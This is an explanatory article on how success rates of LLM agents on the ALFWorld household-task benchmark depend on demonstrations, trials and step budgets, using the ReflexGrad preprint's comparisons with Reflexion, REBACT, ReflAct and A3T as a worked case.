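# Comparing zero-shot first-trial results of LLM agents with few-shot multi-trial baselines

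## What do zero-shot, few-shot, first-trial and multi-trial results measure?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions in an environment such as a web browser, a file system or a text game. At each step, the program describes the current situation to the model, the model generates a command, and the environment executes it and returns a new description. Researchers usually grade agents by success rate, the share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent completes.

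Success rates on the same tasks can measure different things, depending on how the agent was tested. In few-shot tests, the model's input includes examples of solved tasks, while in zero-shot tests it includes none. First-trial results count a task as solved only if the agent completes it on the first attempt. Multi-trial results let the agent start over, a dozen times in one well-known case, and count a success on any attempt. Some papers compare rates obtained in these different ways, including *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025), a preprint about an agent of the same name.

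### One household task, from reset to success

In *ALFWorld* (2020), Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues turned the scenes of ALFRED, an older image-based benchmark, into text games about household chores, such as "Heat a tomato and put it in the cabinet." Many papers on LLM agents report a score on these games.

The game starts with a reset, which puts the objects in their places and the agent in the middle of a room. The opening text states the goal and lists the furniture (cabinets, a countertop, a fridge, a microwave), but not what is on or inside it, so the agent has to search. Suppose the agent begins with *go to fridge 1*, and the game replies that the fridge is closed. The agent then issues *open fridge 1*, and the game lists the contents. If they include a tomato, the agent issues *take tomato 1 from fridge 1*, *go to microwave 1* and *heat tomato 1 with microwave 1*. It then completes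 the task with *go to cabinet 1*, *open cabinet 1* and *put tomato 1 in cabinet 1*, for a total of eight commands.

Behind the text, the game stores the state of the room as a set of facts, such as that the microwave is closed and has a mug in it, and each valid command changes some of them. When the facts satisfy the goal, the game reports success, so no person or model has to judge the run. A command that cannot work changes no facts and returns only "Nothing happens", without explanation. In the May 2026 revision of their preprint, Kadu and Krishnan describe a run on this tomato task in which the agent took the tomato from the fridge and tried to heat it on the stove. After four steps with little progress, a diagnostic routine inside ReflexGrad generated the advice that heating in ALFWorld requires a microwave, and the agent finished at step 11.

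At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t based on the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), which is the transcript so far. Researchers can add other text to the context, such as a list of commands, a worked example, or notes on an earlier failure, and this text can also affect the agent's choice. Evaluation procedures differ mostly in what the context contains and how often the game restarts.

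### The 134 tasks, and scores on them in 2026

ALFWorld has 3,553 training games and two test sets. The "seen" set reuses rooms from training with the objects rearranged. The "unseen" set, which most papers on LLM agents use, has rooms that do not appear in training.

| Task type | Example | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put a plate on the coffee table | 24 |
| Examine in Light | examine a book under the lamp | 18 |
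| Clean & Place | clean the knife and put it in the drawer | 31 |
| Heat & Place | heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 23 |
| Cool & Place | cool a pan and put it on the countertop | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | find two pencils and put them in the drawer | 17 |
| All | | 134 |

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) points out that these 134 tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because they take place in only four scenes.

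The best agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained in 2020, by imitation of an expert program, solved 37% of the unseen text games. Scores published in 2026 range from about 2% to 100%. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 2.1%. Qwen2.5-7B with a standard prompting method and no training on the games solved 15.6%. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), six models scored between 38.8% and 64.2% with one attempt per task. *SkillMAS* (2026) reports 94.0% for a system of several cooperating agents. Ning and colleagues tested an agent that writes a short program for the whole chore instead of one command at a time. Two of its three variants solved all 134 tasks, with up to 100 actions and five plan repairs per task; the third solved 127.

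At least some agents have solved the benchmark under generous conditions, but scores can vary across most of the scale depending on the model and the conditions. *SkillMAS* lists its own system's score alongside published scores ranging from 43.3% to 93.0%, and states in the caption that the table is "not a protocol-matched leaderboard".

The averaging method also varies. *EVOKE* (2026) distinguishes micro success, the share of games solved, from macro success, the mean of the success rates for the six task types. *ECOS* (2026) defines macro success the same way. The two measures can differ by a few points. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, one of the models with 38.8% micro success did well on the small task types but badly on cleaning, the largest, so its macro success works out to 42.5%.

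### Trials and demonstrations

A *trial*, or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, from the reset until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its step budget. The *step budget* is the maximum number of actions per trial. It is 15 in the main GPT-5 result of Kadu and Krishnan, 50 in *EVOKE* and 100 in the experiments of Ning and colleagues. If the tomato is in the ninth closed cabinet the agent searches, a budget of 15 is too small, because going to nine cabinets and opening each takes 18 actions.

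A *demonstration* is a worked example placed in the agent's prompt before the new task. For a cleaning task, it might show someone checking the fridge for a lettuce, finding it on the dining table, washing it at the sink and putting it back on the table, with every command and reply written out. An instruction gives the agent less information than a demonstration. For example, *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) prints a prompt that lists ten permitted commands, including "heat [object] with [object]". A model can infer from that line that heating requires a second object, but it still has to work out that the second object should be a microwave.

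*Zero-shot* means a run with no demonstrations, and *few-shot* means a run with a few. A zero-shot prompt often still contains instructions. "1-shot" usually means one demonstration, as in Kadu and Krishnan's tables, but some papers use it for a single attempt, so the term needs defining wherever it appears. Shridhar and colleagues call a result zero-shot when an agent trained only on the text games moves to the visual version of the same chores without further training there.

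An agent's *first exposure* to a task is its first trial on it, with nothing carried over from earlier trials on that task. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) bases its whole evaluation on this condition. The agent gets "one chance" at each new task because many real tasks cannot be retried. For example, a cook who ruins the ingredients cannot get them back.

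*First-trial success* is the share of tasks solved on the first trial. *Cumulative success*, written SR@T, is the share solved at least once within T trials, so it never falls as T grows. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports both SR@1, which is first-trial success, and SR@5. With the open model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, its best method scored 65.7% on SR@1 and 84.3% on SR@5, so the same agent could look mediocre or strong if only one figure were reported.

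The number of demonstrations and the number of trials are separate choices. An agent can have two demonstrations and one trial, or no demonstrations and ten trials. The two best-known few-shot methods use the same demonstrations but different numbers of trials.

### How ReAct and Reflexion work

*ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, introduced a prompting method of the same name that lets the model generate thoughts as well as commands. A *thought* is a line of free text, such as a plan or a guess about where knives tend to be. It changes nothing in the room (the game just returns "OK."), but it joins the transcript, and every later choice depends on it. Yao and colleagues did no training for ALFWorld. They wrote out three solved tasks of each type, including thoughts, and made six prompts per type, one for each ordered pair of the three examples. With the language model PaLM-540B,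 the six prompts solved 57% of the unseen tasks on average, 48% at worst and 71% at best. Without thoughts in the examples, the best prompt solved 45%. In one run without thoughts, the agent picked up a knife, tried to clean it before walking to the sink, got "Nothing happens", and kept repeating the same few commands. The 71%, which the paper labels "best of 6", is the score of the best prompt, not the result of six attempts at each task. The agent had one trial per task with each prompt.

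*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) runs ReAct on GPT-3 with the same two demonstrations, but adds an outer loop that retries failed tasks. The game signals success but not when a run has become hopeless, so the program stops a trial if the same command has brought the same reply for more than three cycles, or if the agent has used more than 30 actions. The model then receives the failed transcript and generates a *reflection*, a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead. The program saves the reflection, resets the game and starts a new trial of the same task with the last three reflections in the prompt. The model's weights don't change. In a printed example, the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent takes the mug from desk 1, looks for a lamp on desk 2, and fails. The reflection records that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial the agent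 needs only three commands to go to desk 1, take the mug and switch on the lamp. The reflection helps here partly because the reset restores the same room, with the lamp in the same place. The agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials, a cumulative success rate (SR@12) of 97%. For their baseline, *retry without memory*, Shinn and colleagues reset and retried failed tasks without reflections.

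### A notation for success rates

It helps to write a success rate with its conditions attached:

S(method, model, demonstrations, trials, tasks)

With one trial, S is first-trial success. With more than one it is cumulative success unless the text says otherwise. The step budget has no place in the brackets and has to be stated separately, as does any averaging over prompts or runs; a figure that combines several trials, prompts or runs in whatever way is an *aggregate result*. Four results on the 134 unseen tasks then look like this:

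| Method | Model | Demonstrations | Trials | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | PaLM-540B | 2 | 1 | 57% (mean of six prompts) |
| ReAct with Reflexion | GPT-3 | 2 | up to 12 | 97% |
| Plain prompting | GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 46.3% (mean of ten runs) |
| ReflexGrad | GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 88.1% (mean of ten runs) |

The two GPT-5 rows, both from the revision by Kadu and Krishnan, differ only in their first argument. If they also have the same step budget, this is a *matched comparison*, and the 41.8-point gap measures what ReflexGrad adds to GPT-5 on these tasks, including the effect of its many extra model calls.

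Reflexion's success rate is 8.9 points higher than ReflexGrad's, but four arguments of S differ between them. Reflexion had two demonstrations and up to twelve trials, ReflexGrad had a model several generations newer, and the methods themselves differ. Reflexion could be the better method, or it could equally be the weaker one, with the demonstrations and extra trials more than making up for its older model. When several arguments of S differ at once, the gap between two success rates reflects their combined effect, so it doesn't show which method is better.

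## What did one published comparison put side by side?

In the first version of their preprint, from November 2025, Kadu and Krishnan tested ReflexGrad on nine ALFWorld tasks from three of the six task types. The agent ran on GPT-5 without demonstrations and had up to 28 steps per trial. It solved six of the nine tasks (67%) on its first trial, labeled "Trial 0". The same table lists higher scores for four older methods: 91% for Reflexion, 93% each for REBACT and ReflAct, and 96% for A3T.

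Kadu and Krishnan described the older scores as "aggregate with few-shot", meaning that those agents had several trials as well as demonstrations. They called their own setting "strictly harder" and their result "competitive with few-shot baselines". ReflexGrad trailed the other four by 24 to 29 points, so "competitive" makes sense only if the harder setting lowers an agent's score by about that much. Readers need to know the conditions behind each older score to judge whether it does.

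The preprint's reference entries for REBACT, ReflAct and A3T have different titles and authors from the papers that introduced methods with these names. Tracing the rows by method name instead leads to four papers, and two of the preprint's four scores differ from the scores in those papers.

### The scores for Reflexion and REBACT

The 91% for Reflexion matches a result in Shinn and colleagues' abstract on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. In that experiment, the agent writes a function, generates up to six unit tests, runs them, reflects on any failures and revises the code before submitting a final answer. GPT-4 without Reflexion scored 80%. On ALFWorld, Reflexion scored 97% over 12 trials.

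The table in the first version also lists Reflexion as a 6-shot method. Shinn and colleagues used six examples for step-by-step reasoning on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Elsewhere in the same version, Kadu and Krishnan call Reflexion 2-shot, which is right for ALFWorld. The row therefore seems to pair a score from a coding test with the prompt for HotPotQA.

In *ReAct Meets ActRe*, the paper that introduced A3T, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) checked Reflexion's public logs and found that the agent had indeed reached 97% by its eleventh trial. Their breakdown by task type implies that the four unsolved tasks were one Pick & Place, two Clean & Place and one Cool & Place. For a table of first-trial results, though, the matching figure would be Reflexion's score on its first trial, when the agent has no reflections to read and is simply ReAct with two demonstrations.

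The table gives REBACT's score as 93%, which is too low. *Reflect before Act* (Zeng, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that REBACT solved 98.51% of the 134 unseen tasks, or 132 of them. None of the paper's ALFWorld success rates, overall or for a single task type, is 93%. The table may have confused REBACT with the similarly named ReflAct, which did score 93%, but this is only a guess.

In a single call, REBACT has the model state whether its last action was a mistake, generate a correction if it was, and propose the next action. The program executes any correction first. For example, an agent that had tried to clean a knife before walking to the sink could use the correction to go to the sink. On ALFWorld, 8.7% of the calls led to corrections. This happens within one trial, and Zeng and colleagues describe no resets or second attempts. Their prompt contains solved examples, but they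 don't state how many. They ran every method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Plain ReAct already solved 91.79% of the tasks with that model, so REBACT itself added 6.72 percentage points.

### The scores for ReflAct and A3T

The other two scores are correct, but neither is an aggregate over trials.

ReflAct changes one instruction in ReAct, telling the model to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before each action. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReflAct* that ReAct's thoughts focus too narrowly on the next action, so the agent loses track of where it is or what it is holding. In one of their failed runs, the agent goes to wash a bar of soap it never picked up. At a cabinet containing a spray bottle, a ReAct agent might note that it has found the bottle and should take it, while a ReflAct agent notes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle, and is closer to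 its goal of placing it on the toilet.

With GPT-4o and one demonstration, ReflAct solved 93.3% of the 134 tasks, compared with 85.1% for ReAct and 76.1% for an agent that generated no thoughts. Kim and colleagues call this "trial 0" performance, the term also used in the ReflexGrad table. When they added Reflexion's outer loop for three trials, ReflAct's rate rose to 94.8%, or two more tasks. Kadu and Krishnan used the 93.3% figure, which comes from a single trial.

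A3T is a training method in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on transcripts of ALFWorld games. The first transcripts came from GPT-3.5, which played 600 of the training games with one demonstration in its prompt. In each later round, the newly trained agent played the same 600 games. For every game the agent failed, a program collected 40 more attempts, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. A second prompted model wrote a reason for each random action, so the transcript still read as a thought followed by a command. The next round of training used the successful attempts and the agent's own failures, which the training taught it to avoid.

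A3T's four agents solved 86%, 94%, 96% and 95% of the unseen tasks with one trial per task. The table in the ReflexGrad preprint lists the best result, 96%. The third agent, which achieved it, also did best on a separate set of 60 validation tasks, so a researcher could have picked it without looking at the test scores. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues call the 96% a "1-shot success rate", meaning one attempt. A reader who took "1-shot" to mean one demonstration would put A3T among the few-shot methods. The abstract also reports a 100% success rate, which counts a task as solved if any of the four agents solved it.

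### How accurate was "aggregate with few-shot"?

| Method | Score in the first version | Score in the source | Model | Demonstrations | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 91% | 97% | GPT-3 | 2 | up to 12 |
| REBACT | 93% | 98.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | some | 1 |
| ReflAct | 93% | 93.3% | GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| A3T | 96% | 96% | Mistral-7B | fine-tuned on 600 games | 1 |
| ReflexGrad | 67% (6 of 9 tasks) | | GPT-5 | 0 | 1 |

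The label fits Reflexion, but Reflexion's score is wrong. For REBACT and ReflAct, "few-shot" is fair if one demonstration counts as a few, but "aggregate" is false. Both words are misleading for A3T, since fine-tuning on hundreds of games gives a model much more than a few examples in a prompt.

These corrections weaken the case for ReflexGrad. Three of the four older agents needed only one trial. ReflexGrad's 67% on a first trial might have looked good if all four had needed many trials to reach 91% to 96%. With the scores from the sources, ReflexGrad trails by 27 to 32 points, and extra trials can explain part of the gap only for Reflexion.

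"Strictly harder" also goes too far, because it means that ReflexGrad's setting was harder in at least one way and easier in none. The lack of demonstrations did make it harder, but the agent had a newer model than any of the other four agents and faced nine tasks of three types instead of 134 tasks of six. Each of the nine tasks changes the success rate by 11 percentage points, and six successes in nine are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to just over 90%. Kadu and Krishnan were right to warn that the settings differed, but they gave the wrong reasons in their table, which doesn't support the word "competitive".

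### The agent in the revision of May 2026

The revision has a new title and a much larger experiment, and it makes the narrower claim that an agent can recover from its own mistakes within a single trial. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026), the slides for a July workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, illustrates the problem with an agent that has to put a clean mug on a coffee table. At step 3, the agent wrongly decides that the mug is in a cabinet, and it opens one cabinet after another until it runs out of steps.

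ReflexGrad tries to catch this while the trial is still running. At the start, the model splits the task into three to eight subgoals. The program also keeps a *policy*, a short text of instructions that goes into the prompt at every step. After each action, a separate call to the model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10. Two processes use these scores to rewrite the policy:

- The fast process runs every three steps. One call lists what went wrong in the last few steps, a second proposes a change, and a third rewrites the policy. The procedure comes from TextGrad, a method that improves a text through written criticism, in loose analogy to the way gradients improve a neural network's weights.
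- The slow process runs when five scores in a row fall below 4. One call lists the failed actions, a second names the mistaken assumption behind them, and a third generates a plan of one to three subgoals. The program then suspends the fast process for five steps. Otherwise, in early tests, it reacted to the scores that were still low and steered the agent back towards the approach that had failed.

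The slow process resembles Reflexion's reflections, except that the agent continues from where it is, in a room that does not reset. The new plan therefore has to account for anything the agent has already broken or misplaced.

The main experiment covers 134 tasks with no demonstrations, one trial and a stated budget of 15 steps. The scores are means of ten runs:

| Agent | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
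| Plain prompting | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Slow process alone ("Reflexion-only") | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| Fast process alone ("TextGrad-only") | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| ReflexGrad | 88.1% | 75.4% |

This is far better evidence than the nine tasks of the first version. Each column is a matched comparison. On GPT-5, the slow process alone adds 6.7 points and the fast process alone adds 23.1. Together they add 41.8, which is 12.0 more than the sum of their separate gains. The number of model calls isn't matched, but that doesn't easily explain the extra 12.0 points. ReflexGrad makes about 60 more calls per task than plain prompting, while the two processes on their own make about 25 and 40 more.

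Kadu and Krishnan also tested the agent outside ALFWorld. It solved 89% of nine tasks in TextWorld, another family of text games, compared with 56% for plain prompting. It solved 16 of 20 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer desktop, compared with 14 for plain prompting. They present both results as signs that the method can be applied elsewhere and make no statistical claim about them.

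### The new comparison with older methods

For the smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, the revision has a table that does what the first version's table did not. It shows the demonstrations and the approximate number of model calls for every row:

| Method | Demonstrations | Calls per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 10 | 65.7% |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 55 | 68.7% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 1 | 100 | 69.7% |
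| LATS | 1 | 140 | 72.7% |
| ReflexGrad | 0 | 100 | 75.4% |
| ReflAct | 1 | 10 | 80.6% |

Self-Refine, Tree of Thoughts and LATS are general methods that use extra computation on each decision. None of their original papers reports ALFWorld scores, so Kadu and Krishnan wrote their own versions. In their Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites each action before the agent takes it. In their Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes three actions, scores them and picks the best. Their LATS also considers three actions, but the model simulates two steps ahead for each. To check their versions of Tree of Thoughts and LATS, they ran them on the puzzles and questions used in the original papers and came within two points of the published results.

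ReflexGrad beats all three without the demonstration that they had. A demonstration normally helps, so this mismatch probably works against ReflexGrad and makes its lead more convincing. The lead over LATS is only 2.7 points, which is still more than the variation between runs would explain. However, Kadu and Krishnan chose ReflexGrad's thresholds after trials on a small pilot set of tasks, while the other methods ran with published or default settings. When they varied those thresholds on GPT-5, the score moved between 84.3% and 88.1%. That 3.8-point range is wider than the lead over LATS, so a similar amount of tuning might have raised LATS to the same score.

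Kadu and Krishnan call the table "compute-matched", but the label fits only Tree of Thoughts. It looks especially odd for ReflAct, which scores 5.2 points higher than ReflexGrad with about a tenth of the calls. In the revision, they acknowledge this result, writing that they "do not claim parity" with ReflAct and that the two methods are not "directly comparable on a single accuracy axis". REBACT and A3T no longer appear.

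The revision still describes ReflAct as a method that learns across trials, although it reflects at every step of a single trial. The origin of the ReAct and ReflAct rows is also hard to check. Kadu and Krishnan credit these scores to the conference version of the ReflAct paper, but the four models in the preprint by Kim and colleagues do not include Qwen-3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the closest of the four in size, ReAct solved 29.1% of tasks and ReflAct solved 60.5%.

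### Why Reflexion scores 53% in one paper and 97% in another

The revision correctly reports 97% for the original Reflexion, compared with its own result of 53.0%. Kadu and Krishnan explain that the published agent had two demonstrations and 12 trials, while theirs had no demonstrations and one trial. They conclude that the gap measures the value of those two advantages, not the quality of the written self-criticism.

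The first half of this is surely part of the answer, but the 44 points can't measure the effect of demonstrations and trials alone, because other things changed too. The original agent ran on GPT-3 and could take about 30 actions before a reset, while the new one ran on GPT-5 and could take 15. They are also different programs despite their similar names, since the original reflects only between trials and "Reflexion-only" reflects during the trial.

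The newer model should have raised the score, so the other differences together may account for more than 44 points. A second pair of results suggests the same. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 76.1% of the tasks with one demonstration and no thoughts. In the revision, GPT-5 solved 46.3% with plain prompting. The older model is unlikely to be 30 points better at household chores, so most of this gap probably comes from the test conditions.

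### What is still unmatched or unclear

The step budgets are still hard to compare. Kim and colleagues mention a limit on trial length but give no number, so the ReflAct agent may have had far more than 15 steps. ReflexGrad's budget on Qwen-3-8B is also uncertain. The revision gives 15 steps for its main results, but its failure analysis, which covers a run with the same score as the average (101 of 134), refers to a budget of 55.

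Kadu and Krishnan report success rates on GPT-5 of 56.0% with 5 steps, 76.1% with 10, 88.1% with 15 and 90.3% with 20. The 5-step figure is hard to reconcile with the game. Even if an agent finds everything at once, it normally needs at least six commands to clean, heat or cool an object and put it away: go to the object, take it, go to the appliance, use it, go to the destination, and put the object down. Tasks with two objects need about eight. These four types make up 92 of the 134 tasks, so an agent could usually finish only the other 42 in five steps, whereas a 56% rate would be 75 tasks. The algorithm in the revision executes one action per step, so the 5-step figure may be a mistake.

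Kadu and Krishnan state that they used the standard 134 tasks, but their counts by type differ from the standard ones. For example, they list 26 cleaning tasks and 22 with two objects, while the standard unseen set has 31 and 17. They either sorted some tasks differently or used a different selection. The effect on the overall success rate is probably small. Applying ReflexGrad's success rate for each type on Qwen-3-8B to the standard counts gives an overall rate of about 76%, close to the 75.4% in the table.

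The remaining factor is the demonstration. Kadu and Krishnan trace ReflexGrad's deficit against ReflAct to two task types, Heat & Place and Examine in Light, where it solved 13 of 22 and 10 of 20 tasks in the run they analysed. They attribute 21 of that run's 33 failures to missing knowledge, such as that heating requires a microwave, and argue that a demonstration supplies this knowledge directly. The revision doesn't break down ReflAct's results by task type, so readers can't check where its advantage lies. The one ALFWorld demonstration that Kim and colleagues print for ReflAct is the task with the spray bottle and the toilet. It contains no microwave or lamp, so if it helped with heating and examining, it must have done so other than by supplying that knowledge directly.

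## What does a demonstration give an agent, and how much is it worth?

ReflexGrad ran without demonstrations and most of the older agents had at least one, so the gap between their results is hard to interpret without knowing how much a demonstration matters. On agent tasks, researchers who added one or two demonstrations to an otherwise unchanged agent have measured effects ranging from a gain of 12 points to a loss of 21. The effect depends on what the agent is missing and how well the example fits the task.

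### What one ALFWorld demonstration contains

ReAct's prompt for ALFWorld has one sentence of instruction ("Interact with a household to solve a task") before the two solved examples. The model has to get anything else it needs to know about the game from the examples or from its own training. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reprints part of an example in which the agent has to put a spray bottle on a toilet. The example begins with a thought listing likely places for a spray bottle, such as the cabinets, the countertop and the sink. The agent goes to cabinet 1, finds a cloth and some soap, and keeps looking until it finds the bottle.

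Kadu and Krishnan name three things that an ALFWorld demonstration carries:

- The form of valid commands, such as *take spraybottle 2 from cabinet 2*, with a number for each object and the place it comes from.
- A way of searching, which is to go through the likely furniture piece by piece.
- The link between actions and appliances: the microwave heats, the fridge cools, and the desk lamp is for examining things in light.

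The spray-bottle example covers only the first two. ReAct's examples always match the task's type, so for a heating task they include the microwave and also give the right order of steps. But someone has to sort the tasks by type beforehand.

Some of this information is easier to get without a demonstration than the rest. A list of permitted commands can replace the examples of command form, and most language models can guess that a spray bottle might be in a bathroom cabinet. The rules for appliances are harder to guess because some are specific to the game. For example, an agent in ALFWorld can heat a tomato only with the microwave, even though a real stove would also work.

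### Where ReflexGrad failed without a demonstration

Kadu and Krishnan attribute 21 of the 33 failures in ReflexGrad's run on Qwen-3-8B to missing knowledge about appliances, 8 to not reaching the right place in time, and 4 to the model's progress scores, which kept rewarding irrelevant actions. None of these categories concerns command format, so the agent apparently got the format right without an example.

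Their figures by task type also show how much the model matters. The GPT-5 column here follows from the percentage differences that they print.

| Task type | Tasks | Solved with Qwen-3-8B | Solved with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| Clean & Place | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Pick Two & Place | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Cool & Place | 22 | 17 | 19 |
| Heat & Place | 22 | 13 | 18 |
| Examine in Light | 20 | 10 | 16 |
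| All | 134 | 101 | 118 |

Heating and examining tasks account for 19 of the smaller model's 33 failures. Kadu and Krishnan attribute 21 of the failures to missing knowledge, so at least two of those must come from other task types. With GPT-5, the same program solved 11 more of the heating and examining tasks. The larger model seems to have had or guessed much of the information the smaller one lacked, so a demonstration would have less to add.

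"Missing knowledge" may also be too simple a label. In the tomato task, the diagnostic routine identified the microwave without outside information, so the fact was already in the model and a demonstration would only have served as a reminder. In the failed heating tasks, according to Kadu and Krishnan, the diagnosis established only that nothing was heating up and never identified the right appliance.

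Their example of a navigation failure is a task to examine a keychain in light. The agent tried the ceiling lights, the diagnosis was that the game requires a desk lamp, and the agent then searched a bedroom, a study and a guest room until its steps ran out. The lamp was in the dining room. An ALFWorld game takes place in a single room, so it is safer to treat this account as an illustration than as a log.

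If a demonstration had prevented all 21 knowledge failures and changed nothing else, ReflexGrad's success rate in this run would have risen from 75% to 91%. Kadu and Krishnan never ran ReflexGrad with a demonstration, so nobody knows how much one would have helped.

### What happened when researchers swapped the examples

The best-known experiments on this question are from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Verma and colleagues kept ReAct's program and changed only the examples in the prompt. They ran two versions of GPT-3.5 on all 134 tasks. Because of the cost, they ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60 tasks, ten of each type. The table gives success rates in percent.

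| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type as the task | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Two of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Same type, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Same type, solved by the shortest route | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |

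With two examples of the wrong task type, all four models' scores fell to single digits, partly because the prompt could lack a command the task required. For heating tasks, Verma and colleagues substituted examples of putting an object somewhere. Those examples contain no *heat* command, and ReAct's prompt has no separate list of commands, so the command never appeared in the prompt.

Command form can't explain everything, though. In another test, GPT-3.5-Instruct had to put two objects in a place after seeing examples with one object. Those examples contained every command the task required, and the agent only had to repeat the steps for the second object, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the closest example in the prompt rather than reasoning about the task.

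The thoughts in the examples seem to have mattered less than the commands, at least for the GPT models. When Verma and colleagues replaced the thoughts with stock phrases unrelated to the task, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 30.0%, GPT-3.5-Instruct 41.0% and GPT-4 36.6%, all close to or above their normal scores. Claude 3 Opus, however, dropped from 56.6% to 30.0%.

All of these runs include at least some examples. A wrong example could well be worse than none, since the model may copy the wrong routine. The collapse to single digits therefore reflects the effect of bad demonstrations on old models and does not show how those models would perform zero-shot.

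### The same agent with and without an example

Three papers on quite different agents allow a more direct comparison. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) had language models craft items in a simulation of Minecraft's crafting screen. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, on solved tasks and then tried adding a demonstration to its prompt. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated two-armed robot.

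| Agent | Task | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, two examples | Minecraft crafting | 53% | 65% | +12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one visual example | robot tasks | 31.0% | 35.8% | +4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one text example | robot tasks | 31.0% | 29.0% | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, one example | ALFWorld | 71.9% | 67.4% | −4.5 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, one example | science experiments | 66.0 | 55.1 | −10.9 |
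| Fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, one example | online shopping | 61.8 | 40.5 | −21.3 |

The figures for science experiments and shopping are average rewards out of 100 and include partial credit. The others are success rates.

The Minecraft result, also on a model from 2024, is the clearest gain. It is surprising because the agent already had a lot of help without the examples. In both conditions, the system prompt explained the format of every command and the rules of the crafting grid, and a search command returned the exact recipe for any item. The examples therefore added little information about the game, but they changed the agent's routine. Both examples begin with a recipe search, and the agent searched 2.4 times per task on average with them, compared with 1.6 times without them. It also declared tasks impossible half as often. The benefit was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, where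 success rose from 57% to 82%, while on hard tasks it rose only from 26% to 30%. Dagan and colleagues made this comparison on only one model.

The evidence is weaker for current agents. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 34 tasks, in 340 combinations of task and object layout. In one condition, the model received images and gripper positions from a successful run of the same task in another layout. In the other, it received a text description of the same movements. Success across all the tasks went down.

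Wang, Dang and colleagues tried the idea again with a better control program, which kept the full history of the episode and interrupted every motion after 20 control steps so the model could look again. They ran 111 episodes across 42 tasks. The visual example raised the average score on memory tasks from 49.6 to 70.0 but lowered it on open-ended tasks from 48.1 to 36.6. Some of this is probably noise, because each group had so few episodes. They conclude that neither kind of example is clearly better than none.

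The fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B scored lower on all three of its benchmarks with an example in its prompt. Chen and colleagues suspect that the example took up too much of the model's limited context and may have differed too much from the task. The training probably matters too, since a model trained on thousands of solved tasks has little left to learn from one more example.

The same model can score very differently with the same number of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 11.9% of the unseen ALFWorld tasks with one demonstration, while Kim and colleagues measured 76.1% even without thoughts. Whatever the cause, the two scores aren't comparable just because both are labeled "1-shot".

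### Why examples can hurt a reasoning model

Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Most recent frontier models work this way, and the case for giving them demonstrations is much less clear.

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested demonstrations under conditions that should have favoured them. For each question, a search program found similar problems in a collection of 114,000, and the prompt included long, high-quality solutions to them. The questions came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. All five models did worse with examples than without them, and worse still with more examples. On AIME, accuracy dropped by roughly 6% to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA, it dropped by 1% to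 5% with one and 4% to 8% with three.

They found two kinds of error. Sometimes the example was worded so much like the question that the model treated them as the same problem and copied steps that didn't apply. In other cases the example contained a useful method, but the model failed to adapt it. In one question, the model had to find ways to choose chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The example had turned a rule into a list of forbidden pairs of neighbours. The model should have listed forbidden groups of three, but it applied the stricter rule that no two chosen chairs may be adjacent.

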